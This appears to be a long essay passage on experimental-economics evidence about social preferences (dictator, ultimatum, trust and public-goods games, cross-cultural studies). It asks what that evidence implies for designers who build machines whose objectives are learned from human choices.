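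Suppose a designer sees only the basic game, where 74% chose $5 each, and concludes that people care about the other player's payoff. A machine built on that conclusion would click the button to reveal the payoffs every time. If she instead trained it to copy what people do when the payoffs are hidden, it would learn that not finding out is a good way to get $6. A purchasing agent trained that way would buy from the cheapest supplier and never check how the supplier treats its workers. Avoiding the information works only when nobody points it out, perhaps because people would be unlikely to endorse it if someone did.

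Adding options can change giving even when the new options are worse for the other player. List (2007) had dictators divide $5 and found that 71% gave something. When he also allowed them to take up to $5 from the other player, only 10% gave anything. Cooper and Kagel point out that, with ordinary preferences over money for oneself and others, the chance to take should affect only the people who were giving nothing. Someone who prefers giving $1 to keeping it all should still prefer it when she can also take money. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, found the same kind of result in similar games and suggested that much of the giving may come from the experiment itself. When the only choice is how much to give, giving looks like what the experimenter wants.

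An experiment with lottery tickets supports Bardsley's suggestion. Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger let dictators spend their 7 Swiss francs on a lottery that lost money on average. According to Cooper and Kagel, the median gift fell from 41% of the sum to zero, and half of the dictators played the lottery. Only 26% played when the lottery was the only option besides keeping the money. It is hard to believe that so many people preferred a bad lottery to helping a stranger and also preferred helping a stranger to keeping the money. More likely, many felt they ought to do something and didn't much mind what it was.

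### Following a rule

A less cynical reading of List's result is that people want to act appropriately, whether or not anyone is watching. Keeping all the money may be rude when the alternative is giving but fairly decent when the alternative is theft, so they would give in the first game and keep the money in the second.

To test explanations of this sort, a researcher has to measure what people think is appropriate without inferring it from the choices it is supposed to explain. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, had one group rate the possible actions in a dictator game and another group play it. The raters read a description of the game and placed each action on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. A rater earned money if her answer matched the most common answer among the others, so she had a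 reason to report what she thought people in general would say, even if she disagreed.

They then used the ratings in a formula for the players:

U = V(own money) + γ · N(action)

V is the value of the money she ends up with, N is how appropriate the raters found the action, and γ (gamma) is how much she cares about acting appropriately. The formula does not include the other player's money.

Krupka and Weber compared two games with the same possible outcomes. In one, the dictator starts with $10 and can give any of it to the other player. In the other, each player starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. People who rated the choices thought it worse to take the other player's $5 than to give nothing out of $10, although the dictator ends with $10 either way. Dictators were more generous in the second game, as the ratings predicted.

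As an invented example, let N be 1 for an equal split, −0.6 for giving nothing and −1 for taking everything, and let money count at face value. An equal split costs the dictator $5 and improves her rating by 1.6 in the first game and by 2 in the second, so she splits if γ is above 3.125 in the first and above 2.5 in the second. A player with a γ of 3 therefore keeps everything in the first game and shares equally in the second. Fitting β to her choices would give a value below 1/2 from the first game and above 1/2 from the second.

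A machine with either β would be wrong about her half the time. With her γ, it could handle both games, but only because the raters had supplied N for each. In a new situation it would need new ratings, which it couldn't get from any amount of data on how people played the old games.

Even people who accept a rule may follow it only under certain conditions. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to. If either belief fails, they may stop even though they still accept the rule. In *Do the right thing: but only if others do so*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) told dictators what earlier players had done and thought right. When the two conflicted, dictators tended to do what the earlier players had done.

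A designer who mistakes conditional rule-following for a fixed preference for equality will build a machine that keeps splitting equally after everyone else has stopped. Whether or not that is desirable, the players don't do it. Building a machine that cooperates only while others do is also risky, because it would start cheating if most of the other software it dealt with did.

Beliefs matter in much the same way for people who follow no rule and simply care about others. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player adds some fraction of the other's payoff to her own but doesn't know the other's fraction. For example, suppose two cooperators earn $3 each, two defectors earn $2 each, and a lone defector earns $4 while a lone cooperator earns nothing, and that a player counts each dollar the other earns as 50 cents of her own.

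If she expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating is worth $4.50 to her and defecting $4, so she cooperates. If she expects him to defect, cooperating is worth $2 and defecting $3, so she defects. To cooperate, she must think he is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Hashidate proves that when players lose more by being exploited than they gain by exploiting, as here, the same payoffs and the same spread of altruism can support both a group in which people cooperate and one in which they don't. This theoretical result doesn't show how often real groups are like that. But it means that a player who defects may be as altruistic as one who cooperates, and a machine that learned from her defection might wrongly infer that other people's money is worth nothing to her.

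### Contributing to a computer

All of these explanations depend on the players understanding the game. A player may contribute to a public-goods pot in the hope of making a profit because she hasn't worked out that she loses money on every unit she puts in.

In a 2013 experiment with 236 participants, Burton-Chellew and West tested whether people contribute to a common pot out of concern for others. Participants who didn't know that their contributions benefited anyone contributed about as much as those who knew. Making the benefit to others clearer reduced contributions. Live Science reported that this implies people may pay into the pot because they don't see how their decisions will affect their earnings.

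A second experiment replaced the other players with computers. It used the strategy method, in which a player fills in a table with how much she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A self-interested player writes zero in every row. Many people, whom economists call conditional cooperators, write larger numbers as the others' contributions rise. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 61.3% of players were conditional cooperators and another 19.2% contributed nothing.

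*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) reports an experiment in which 72 people played with computers, which cannot benefit from anything. The players divided into the same types as people who play with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more. In a later experiment, 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. 83% contributed to the computers, and the average contribution to computers was 89% of the average to humans. Only 7% matched the humans' contributions and gave the computers nothing, as a conditional cooperator who understood the game should.

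If this is right, much of the measured cooperation is a mistake, and a machine designed to treat it as a preference would repeat the mistake deliberately. In a group with three programs that have no use for money, such a machine would contribute 10 of its 20 units and get back only 4, and nobody would be better off.

Defenders of social preferences replied that experimenters can remove confusion. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. Contributions did not change significantly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players extra training before they played with humans or computers. Players contributed significantly more with human partners than with computers, and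 the mix of player types also differed.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, answered that the training had not worked as well as it seemed. Wang, Li and colleagues had asked players how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit when the others had contributed 30 units, and at most 4% got this wrong. But in one of the two experiments, players also answered the 2016 paper's question of whether the income-maximising contribution in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because that contribution is always zero, but 74% got the question wrong. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players know the one-shot answer but imagine that their own contribution can influence the others within the round. They also cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a comprehension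 question after passing a quiz.

The exchange continued through 2024. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) published a second critical letter, and Wang, Li and colleagues argued in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is sound advice for future experiments, but much of the data a designer could use today comes from experiments that did not follow it. Longer instructions do not necessarily help either. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports that 43% of online participants understood the dilemma after short instructions and 32% after long ones.

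Both sides could be largely right. People can contribute to computers by mistake and contribute somewhat more to humans out of concern for them. If so, the best measure of concern is the difference between the two contributions, which was 11% of the contribution to humans in the experiment with 845 people.

However, the subtraction works only if people treat computers as things. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (2023) found no significant difference between cooperation with a computer and with a human in a prisoner's dilemma, but players defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. Wang, Li and colleagues likewise suspect that people contribute to computers mainly because they are used to following social norms. If so, some of what looks like confusion is this habit, and the 11% is too low.

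Another way to test for concern is to increase how much each contributed unit benefits the other players. A player who cares about them should then contribute more. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that doubling the return did not raise contributions in games that people played once. The paper rejects confusion as the reason, partly because only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. This is weak evidence, since most of the people who failed the question about a single round presumably thought they understood it too. Whether or not these players were confused, they don't seem to have been weighing the benefit to others against the cost to themselves.

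Repeated games add a selfish reason to cooperate, which is to encourage others to do the same. In *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans* (2017), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that some people contributed more just from learning that their partners would see what they had done.

Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated games. They write that attempts to separate social preferences from confusion have reached no consensus, and that a widely accepted view is that both affect people's choices. They also found that 21.4% of players kept switching between cooperating and defecting. Earlier researchers had often classified such people as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues argue that the switching has a pattern and deserves its own explanation, but a pattern could come from changing moods, trying out strategies or trying to work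 out the rules.

### What consistent choices prove

The best evidence that giving is not mostly noise or error comes from Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002). They asked whether people give money away in an orderly way, as they might buy apples and bread. Each of 176 people played a series of dictator games in which the price of giving varied, because a token could be worth more or less to the dictator than to the other player.

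The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is used to test whether a person's choices contradict each other. Suppose a dictator has ten tokens, each worth $1 to whoever ends up with it. She keeps four and passes six, so she gets $4 and the other player gets $6. She could have had $7 with $2 for him, and chose not to. Next she has eight tokens, worth $1 each if she keeps them and $2 each to him if she passes them. She keeps seven and passes one, so she gets $7 and he gets $2. She could have kept five and passed three, for $5 and $6, which would have given her $1 more than her first choice and him the same amount. As long as she prefers more money to less, no single ranking of outcomes fits both choices.

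If a person's choices contain no such contradiction, directly or through a chain of choices, a theorem shows that some well-behaved utility function would produce them all. About nine in ten of Andreoni and Miller's participants never contradicted themselves, and nearly all of the others did so only slightly. Roughly 23% always kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to the player for whom they were worth more.

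This is hard to reconcile with the view that dictators give money at random because they feel they must do something. The choices of people who sent tokens to whichever player would gain more from them are especially hard to explain away. These people had to pay attention to the other player's payoff, and they kept everything when tokens were worth more to themselves, which someone trying to make a good impression would be unlikely to do.

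But the test is about order, and many motives are orderly. A dictator who always equalises payoffs because she wants the experimenter to think well of her will pass it, and so will one who is obeying a rule about equal shares. So would a player who wrongly believed that the tokens she passed would come back to her with a profit, provided she held the same wrong belief throughout. One can write down a utility function for each of them, with the other player's money in it, and it will predict their choices in these games perfectly. It would be natural to call the weight on that money altruism, but the theorem says only that the function exists. (Computer scientists have proved a related result about the reward functions that they infer from behaviour.)

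Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving and the number of tokens, but not who would learn of the gift, whether the dictator knew its effect, or whether she could take money. Dana and colleagues and List changed these conditions, and giving fell. A dictator's choices can therefore fit one stable utility function when she knows their effects and a different one when she can avoid finding out. If a designer treats the first function as the dictator's concern for others and builds it into a machine, the machine will keep giving in situations where she would have stopped.

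## Whether the measured preference holds in other settings

A designer who estimates β from dictator games in which people divide $10 in a laboratory wants the estimate to describe how the same people, or people like them, would share other things in other places. Building the machine also changes the players' situation, because they may know that it will learn from their choices, and they may later have to deal with it instead of with one another.

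### From one game to another

In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, each person has one α (envy) and one β (guilt), which apply in every game. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann tested this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). They had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a public-goods game. They estimated each person's α and β from the first two games and used them to predict behaviour in the other two. The formula predicted the behaviour of the group as a whole fairly well, but that of individuals less well.

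The formula can correctly predict how many players contribute to a common pot without predicting which ones. Suppose 40% of players have a β high enough to make them contribute, and 40% do contribute. The formula then gets the total right even if most of the contributors have a low β. That may be good enough for a machine meant to behave like a population, but not for a personal assistant meant to bargain as its owner would.

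People show some consistency between games. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, to play seven games on one day. Two thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were statistically significant, and a few were above 0.4. But a correlation only shows that people who rank high in one game tend to rank high in another. A machine's objective requires a specific value of β, and a player could be among the most generous in both games even if the β that fits her choices is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other.

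A description that fits one game perfectly can also be useless in another. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a language model instructed to offer between $6 and $9. Its offers might match human offers exactly in a $20 dictator game, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. An instruction to be self-interested but fair could work in both games. Manning and Horton therefore recommend fitting simulated players to some games and testing them on games of a different kind.

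To simulate people's social preferences, Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o ratings from 1 to 10 for three traits: concern for the total payoff, self-interest and dislike of inequality. They used a computer search to find three simulated players whose combined choices best matched how people had played six dictator games published by Charness and Rabin in 2002. One player, for example, was rated 1 for concern for the total payoff, 10 for self-interest and 2 for dislike of inequality. They then tested the same three players on 20 games in which a first mover either takes a fixed division or lets a second mover choose between two other divisions. Finally, they invented eight games with three players and recruited 494 people to play them. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of simulated players and the share of people who chose a given option.

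| Games | GPT-4o without traits | GPT-4o with fitted traits |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for fitting | 42 | 20 |
| 20 two-stage games, first mover | 52 | 17 |
| 20 two-stage games, second mover | 29 | 15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 26 | 21 |

GPT-4o without traits is a weak baseline, however. Guessing that half of people would choose each option in every two-stage game would have been off by 21 percentage points for first movers and 27 for second movers. The fitted traits improve on that guess a lot for second movers but only a little for first movers. This makes sense because a second mover only divides money, as in a dictator game, while a first mover also has to guess what someone else will do. In the new three-player games, people were fairly evenly divided in all but one case, so a 50–50 guess might have done about as well as the fitted players.

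Still, the traits seem to capture something like a dislike of inequality that people carry from one game to another. When Manning and Horton replaced them with a liking for the sitcom *New Girl*, a passion for taxidermy and an ability to swim, no combination of ratings brought GPT-4o closer to the human choices, even in the six games used for fitting. However, the fitted traits reduced the error by 22 points in the original games but by only 5 in the newest, and a designer would use them in situations that are newer still.

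Manning and Horton had more success with games about outguessing an opponent. In 1,500 new games, their fitted players assigned on average 1.54 times as much probability to what people did as GPT-4o did without instructions. But those players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, not in what they value.

### Outside the laboratory

The economists Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that the usual games probably exaggerate how much people's concern for others affects their behaviour elsewhere. They write a person's utility as the sum of a moral term and a wealth term:

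U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v is the size of the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely other people are watching. W is the action's effect on her wealth. M is its moral cost or benefit to her, including her discomfort at any harm to others. When she chooses between a share fund and a bond fund, M plays no part, so she maximises her wealth. When the most profitable action has a moral cost, she chooses a less profitable one, and she gives up more profit if the norm is stronger or others are watching more closely.

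Levitt and List point out that few people outside a laboratory make decisions while a researcher records them for later study. If scrutiny is unusually high in the laboratory, choices there will be unusually generous. Hoffman and colleagues tested this in 1994 by arranging a dictator game so that the experimenter could not tell who had given what. The share of dictators who gave at least $3 out of $10 fell from 46% (22 of 48) to 16% (12 of 77). Levitt and List acknowledge that two later experiments cast doubt on this result.

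Levitt and List also expect money to matter more as the stakes rise, although not in every case, since the harm to others grows too. The Fehr–Schmidt formula does not allow for this, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every term by ten and leaves the best choice unchanged. The evidence they cite is mixed. In one dictator experiment, the median offer fell from 40% to 20% of the sum when the sum rose from $10 to $100. In another, there was no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. A designer who uses a β from $10 games in a machine that divides a budget of $100,000 is assuming that β stays the same over a much larger range than these experiments tested.

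List's 2006 study of sports-card dealers directly compares the same group of traders in the laboratory and in their usual market. In the laboratory, the dealers seemed keen to repay a generous price. They supplied better quality when they were paid more, although the rules did not oblige them to, both in an abstract game and when they sold real baseball cards. List then sent buyers to dealers' stands at a card show, where the dealers did not know that they were in an experiment. There, paying more made little difference to the quality of the card unless the buyer could verify the quality and might come back.

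Other field studies also found that people's behaviour changed with the setting. On a British fruit farm where one worker's effort reduced the others' pay, workers limited their effort for one another's sake only when they could see one another. In a study by Benz and Meier, people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of their money in the laboratory.

A designer could not correct for all this by shrinking every estimate by the same amount. Levitt and List mention that people in some occupations, such as the clergy, may care more about others than the average volunteer does. In a trust game in Costa Rica, chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students. The right correction depends on whether the executives also behave this way at work, were more sensitive to being observed, or found the sums too small to care about.

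Colin Camerer's reply, *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011), argues that most experiments are meant to test general theories, not to imitate a particular market, and that laboratory and field results usually agree when researchers match the two settings closely. This is a good defence of experiments as a way to do science, but it is less helpful to a designer, who needs a number for a particular setting, possibly one that nobody has studied.

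Levitt and List wrote that they knew of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory behave similarly outside it, though they expected that someone could find some, and researchers soon did. Of the earlier comparisons that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez discuss, seven found a significant link between a game and a behaviour in the field, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. But positive results are easier to publish, and most of these studies compared one game with one behaviour, so some of the links may be due to chance.

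Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared participants' choices in many games with many behaviours outside the games. The participants came back on another day for an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. On the way out, each met a research assistant who made one request. Of those asked to help carry two boxes downstairs, 88% agreed, and of those asked to lend a phone, 70% did. When the request was for money, 58% gave if it was for a children's charity, 33% if it was for an environmental charity and 50% if it was for the laboratory's own research.

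Almost nothing these participants did in the games predicted what they did outside them. Only one of 48 correlations was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. That one, based on about 30 people, was 0.54, between the money sent in a trust game and donations to the children's charity. The games predicted answers to a questionnaire about past good deeds slightly better, but no correlation with the questionnaire was above 0.2.

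The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), reaches the same conclusion and adds a systematic review of earlier research. The review is usually quoted as finding that 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that behaviour in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it.

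One good reply in defence of the games is that these field situations were a poor match for them. Someone may decline to carry boxes because they are late for a train, and when 88% of people agree, there is little variation to predict. The assistant also asked face to face, so by Levitt and List's own model the participants may have felt more scrutiny in the corridor than at a computer in the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez chose not to pair each game with one situation, because the games have so little context that any pairing would be imprecise. That is reasonable, but their experiment therefore can't show how well a closely matched game would have predicted behaviour in the field.

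The other reply concerns measurement error. A single decision is a noisy measure of a lasting trait, and noise weakens correlations in a way that statisticians can calculate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Reliability is how well a measurement correlates with a repetition of itself. If it were 0.5 for a game and 0.2 for a single request in a corridor, a true correlation of 0.44 between them would be measured as about 0.14. These reliabilities are invented but not absurd. Each request also went to only 44 to 73 people, which makes a correlation that small hard to detect. Even so, if all 48 true correlations had been large enough to be measured as 0.14, roughly eight should have been significant, and only one was. The 48 are not independent of one another, so this is weaker evidence against a link between the games and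 the requests than it seems, but it still isn't encouraging.

If noise is the explanation, people may still have stable social preferences. A designer who wants to copy one person's preferences would then need to observe many of that person's decisions. Copying a population's preferences is easier, because random errors cancel out when averaged over many players. Averaging does not remove the effect of being watched, because it pushes nearly everyone in the same direction.

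### When people know that a machine will learn from them

The players in these experiments thought their choices affected only the money at stake. Someone whose choices will train a machine also has reason to consider how those choices will affect the machine's behaviour.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers in an ultimatum game. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and half supposedly came from an AI system and half from a person. About half of the participants knew that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, by about a third of a standard deviation (converted from the reported test statistic). The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

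These participants might have been protecting their own future earnings. So in a second experiment, with 335 people, Treiman and colleagues added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI they were training. This group rejected low offers as often as people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, a larger difference than in the first experiment.

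Refusing an offer cost participants very little, however. They received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, an average loss of less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

A researcher using the usual formula can mistake a responder's wish to teach the AI for envy. Suppose her α is 0.2 and the money is real. An offer of $3 leaves her $4 behind, so accepting is worth 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2, and she would accept. But if teaching the AI not to make such offers is worth $3 to her, she would refuse. A researcher who leaves the teaching out of the formula will then infer that her α is above 3/4.

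Whether this error does harm depends on what the machine is used for. If it makes offers, an α above 3/4 will lead it to expect refusals and offer more, which is what she wanted. If it responds to offers on her behalf, it will turn down $3 she would have been glad to have, even though there is no longer anyone to teach.

One can argue that the training contaminates the measurement, because a responder's choices no longer show what she would do otherwise. But it may also improve the measurement by bringing her decision closer to what the designer wants to know about. In an ordinary ultimatum game, she decides whether to take some money, while in the training condition she can also influence how a machine will treat people. The people who trained an AI for others had nothing to gain from it, so their choices could be a sort of vote on how machines should behave.

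The later experiments make the second reading harder to defend. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies with the same basic result. They also invited participants back and told them their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept responding as they had during training. Someone who rejects offers in order to teach has no reason to continue when the teaching stops. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

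In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. Accepting low offers would have earned them more during training. It would also have taught the AI to accept low offers, which would have earned more for the participants who were to make offers to it in a later session. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI, rather than working out what will earn them the most.

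A person who objects to lopsided offers on principle might do the same, because she may want every machine to refuse them, even when she is the one making the offer. But the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's news release on the 2024 study, Kool says participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

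In the 2023 experiments, participants did not know how the AI would use their answers. It might have learned to make fair offers, or to find the lowest offer each person would accept. This makes it difficult to treat their choices as votes for how the AI should behave. A designer could get a more informative answer by showing people what the AI does after learning from them and letting them change their choices.

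### When the other player is a machine

Even a perfect measurement of how people treat one another may not describe how they treat a machine. *The art of compensation*, a study of groups that mix people and artificial agents, cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players. The review found that people play more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial, and try to exploit the artificial players. In 2023, by contrast, Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between how people responded to offers from an AI and to offers from a person. They suggest that their online game, which showed each partner only as a simple icon, may not have provoked the usual emotions.

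How differently players treat people and machines also depends on where the players live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 397 people in Japan with 403 in the United States, who played a trust game with either a human or an AI agent. With human partners, 68% of the Japanese first players trusted their partner, and 66% of the second players repaid the trust. The Americans took advantage of an AI agent more readily than of a person, while the Japanese treated both about the same.

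An AI has no use for money, so nobody loses when it is exploited, but this can't fully explain why people exploit it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people played five games with partners who could hand their decisions over to a language model. The partner was still a person with money at stake, yet in all five games players facing the language model made choices that lowered payoffs, compared with players facing a human decision.

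A designer who builds a machine to trust people as much as people trust one another may therefore lose money. Suppose the machine can take a safe $10 or trust someone who will either share, leaving it with $15, or keep everything, leaving it with nothing. Trusting breaks even with the safe $10 if two thirds of people share. If people share that often with one another but slightly less often with a machine, the machine will earn less on average by trusting them than by taking the $10.

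*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people could talk to an agent based on a language model before playing a social dilemma with it. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as people get from one another, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, as human players do. So the most generous objective may not be the best one for getting people to cooperate, and a designer could not discover this by measuring how generous people are.

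### Teaching people to dislike inequality

Even if a designer has measured α and β in the right setting, with the right partner, the values may still change. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (2025) reports that people could pick up both a dislike of having less and a dislike of having more. Participants in its ultimatum experiment first responded to splits that ranged from 90–10 in the proposer's favour to 90–10 in their own. They then learned another person's preferences about unequal splits, and afterwards responded to offers for themselves again.

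The second of these is hard to reconcile with the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Accepting $90 when the proposer gets $10 is worth 90 − 80β to the responder, who therefore refuses only if β is above 9/8. Refusing $70 when the proposer gets $30 requires a β above 7/4. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out any β of 1 or more. If people can acquire a β that high from someone else's example, it is not a fixed feature of their psychology, though the change might wear off soon after the experiment.

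A learned preference is still a real preference. People learn their manners and much of their morality from others, and still mean them. But if α and β depend on whom someone has learned from, an estimate describes people with a particular history, and the designer has to decide whether preferences formed by that history are a good basis for her machine's objective. The machine may also influence people's preferences. If millions of people deal with a bargaining agent that has an α of 0.5, some of them may come to treat unequal offers as it does. A researcher who measured them a few years later could then find an average α close to 0.5 and mistake the agent's influence for evidence that the designer had chosen the right number.

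## Differences between societies, and the biases that game results carry

If people acquire their envy and guilt from others, a researcher's estimates of α and β may depend on where she recruits her players. Economists had little evidence on this until the late 1990s. As Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) recount in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, economists had run the ultimatum game in several countries, but nearly always with university students, who played much the same way in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran it with the Machiguenga, who live by slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. Their most common offer was 15% of the sum, and responders refused only one of 21 offers.

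### Fifteen small-scale societies

Henrich and eleven other field researchers then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers across 12 countries. The players divided one or two days' wages, usually without knowing who their partner was. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports that average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. People did not play as self-interest predicts in any of the 15 societies.

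| Group | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers that responders refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | slash-and-burn farming | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camps), Tanzania | foraging | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | gardening and foraging | 51% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | whale hunting and trade | 58% | not comparable |

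(In Lamalera the researcher showed responders offers that he had made up, so their refusals say little about the real ones.)

The Machiguenga and the Hadza in small camps made almost the same offers, but Hadza responders refused more than a quarter of the offers they received. The Au offered about as much as people in industrial societies do, but they and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below half.

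Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves which familiar situation this strange task resembled, and then acted as they would in that situation. Among the Au and Gnau, someone who accepts a gift, even one he never asked for, has to repay it at a time the giver chooses. Accepting a large gift also puts him in a subordinate position. People there often refuse such gifts, and they may have seen a stranger's offer of 60% as one.

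The Fehr–Schmidt formula has no term for this motive. Accepting 60 out of 100 leaves the responder 20 ahead, which is worth 60 − 20β to her, so she refuses only if β is above 3, while Fehr and Schmidt's limit is 1. A researcher who fitted the formula anyway would conclude that she feels very guilty about being better off, when she may not want to owe anyone a favour.

The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, recognised the public-goods game at once. They called it the *harambee* game, after the Swahili word for a village collection to build a school or a road, and contributed 58% of their money on average. Richer households are expected to give more in a real harambee. Richer Orma did give more in the game, but they offered no more than others in the ultimatum game, which nobody had compared to a harambee. This is good evidence that the players were following a rule for a particular situation,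 because general generosity that increased with wealth should have shown up in both games.

Foraging societies differ from one another as much as other societies do. Aché hunters often leave their kill at the edge of camp and say that they caught nothing, so that others can find the meat and share it out. Hadza hunters also share, but they do so because they fear gossip and ostracism. Many look for ways to avoid sharing, and some wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. In the ultimatum game, the Aché made generous offers even though they had no reason to fear refusal. Many Hadza made low offers, which some responders punished by refusing them.

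These interpretations were made after the results were known, and an ethnographer who knows a society well can probably find a custom to match any offer. The researcher who ran the game with the Aché partly created the match himself, because he helped people understand the game by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals. Henrich and colleagues reply that such variations in procedure are too small to explain the range of offers. One researcher, using the same instructions each time, got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche in Chile and 48% from students in Los Angeles.

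If their reading is even partly right, similar average offers can come from different values. The Au offered 43% on average, the Orma 44% and people in industrial societies about 44%, so a designer who had only these averages would build the same machine for all three. If she then raised its offers to 60% to be generous, an Au responder may take this as an attempt to put him in debt.

### The market explanation

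To explain why the groups differ, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people rely on markets and by how much they gain from working with people outside the family. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who do nearly everything within the family, ranked lowest on the second measure. The whale hunters of Lamalera, who need a dozen or more people to crew a canoe, ranked highest. Offers rose with both rankings, which together explained 68% of the variance between groups. The proposer's sex, age and relative wealth had no significant effect.

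If the relationship were reliable, a designer could work out a suitable offer for a new society from its economy, without running any games there. The 2005 analysis gives an equation that makes this easy to check, where C is the ranking for gains from cooperation and M is a broader market index that also includes settlement size and political complexity.

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × C + 0.012 × M

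In this version the two measures explain 47% of the variance. The Quichua and the Achuar of Conambo, in Ecuador, live side by side and often intermarry. C is 1 for both, and M is 2 for the Quichua and 2.5 for the Achuar, so the equation predicts an offer of about 31% from each. The Quichua offered 25% and the Achuar 43%. The researcher paired players from the two groups randomly, so all the proposers faced the same chance of refusal. With only about 15 proposers in each group, some of the gap may be luck, but a designer who relied on the equation would have mispredicted both groups' offers.

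The field researchers produced the rankings by standing in a line, comparing the group each had studied with those of their neighbours, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that this method is subjective. They also say they cannot tell which way the causation runs. Trading may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to trade.

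The market explanation mostly fails within societies. In six groups, people who worked for wages offered no more than those who didn't, and the Orma were the only group in which they clearly offered more. Tsimane villages differed in how generously people played, but these differences were unrelated to a village's distance from the market town. The explanation could still hold if markets change the customs of a whole society, so that even people who never trade follow them. But then one would expect some difference between Tsimane villages near the town and those far up the river.

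In 2010, Henrich and a larger team published a second round of experiments that used the share of calories people bought rather than produced, instead of a ranking. Across 15 populations, those who bought more again played more fairly. This measure addresses the complaint that the rankings were subjective, but the results do not establish causation.

In a commentary on the 2005 report, Ken Binmore accepted that the framing of a game triggers a social norm the players already have, but he disagreed about what this means. He argued that norms survive in everyday life because people enforce them, and that an Orma household that gives nothing to a real harambee can expect to suffer for it. Nobody enforces the norm in the laboratory, he argued, so players who repeat a public-goods game gradually learn to stop contributing. He cited an experiment in which about 90% of players ended up contributing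 nothing.

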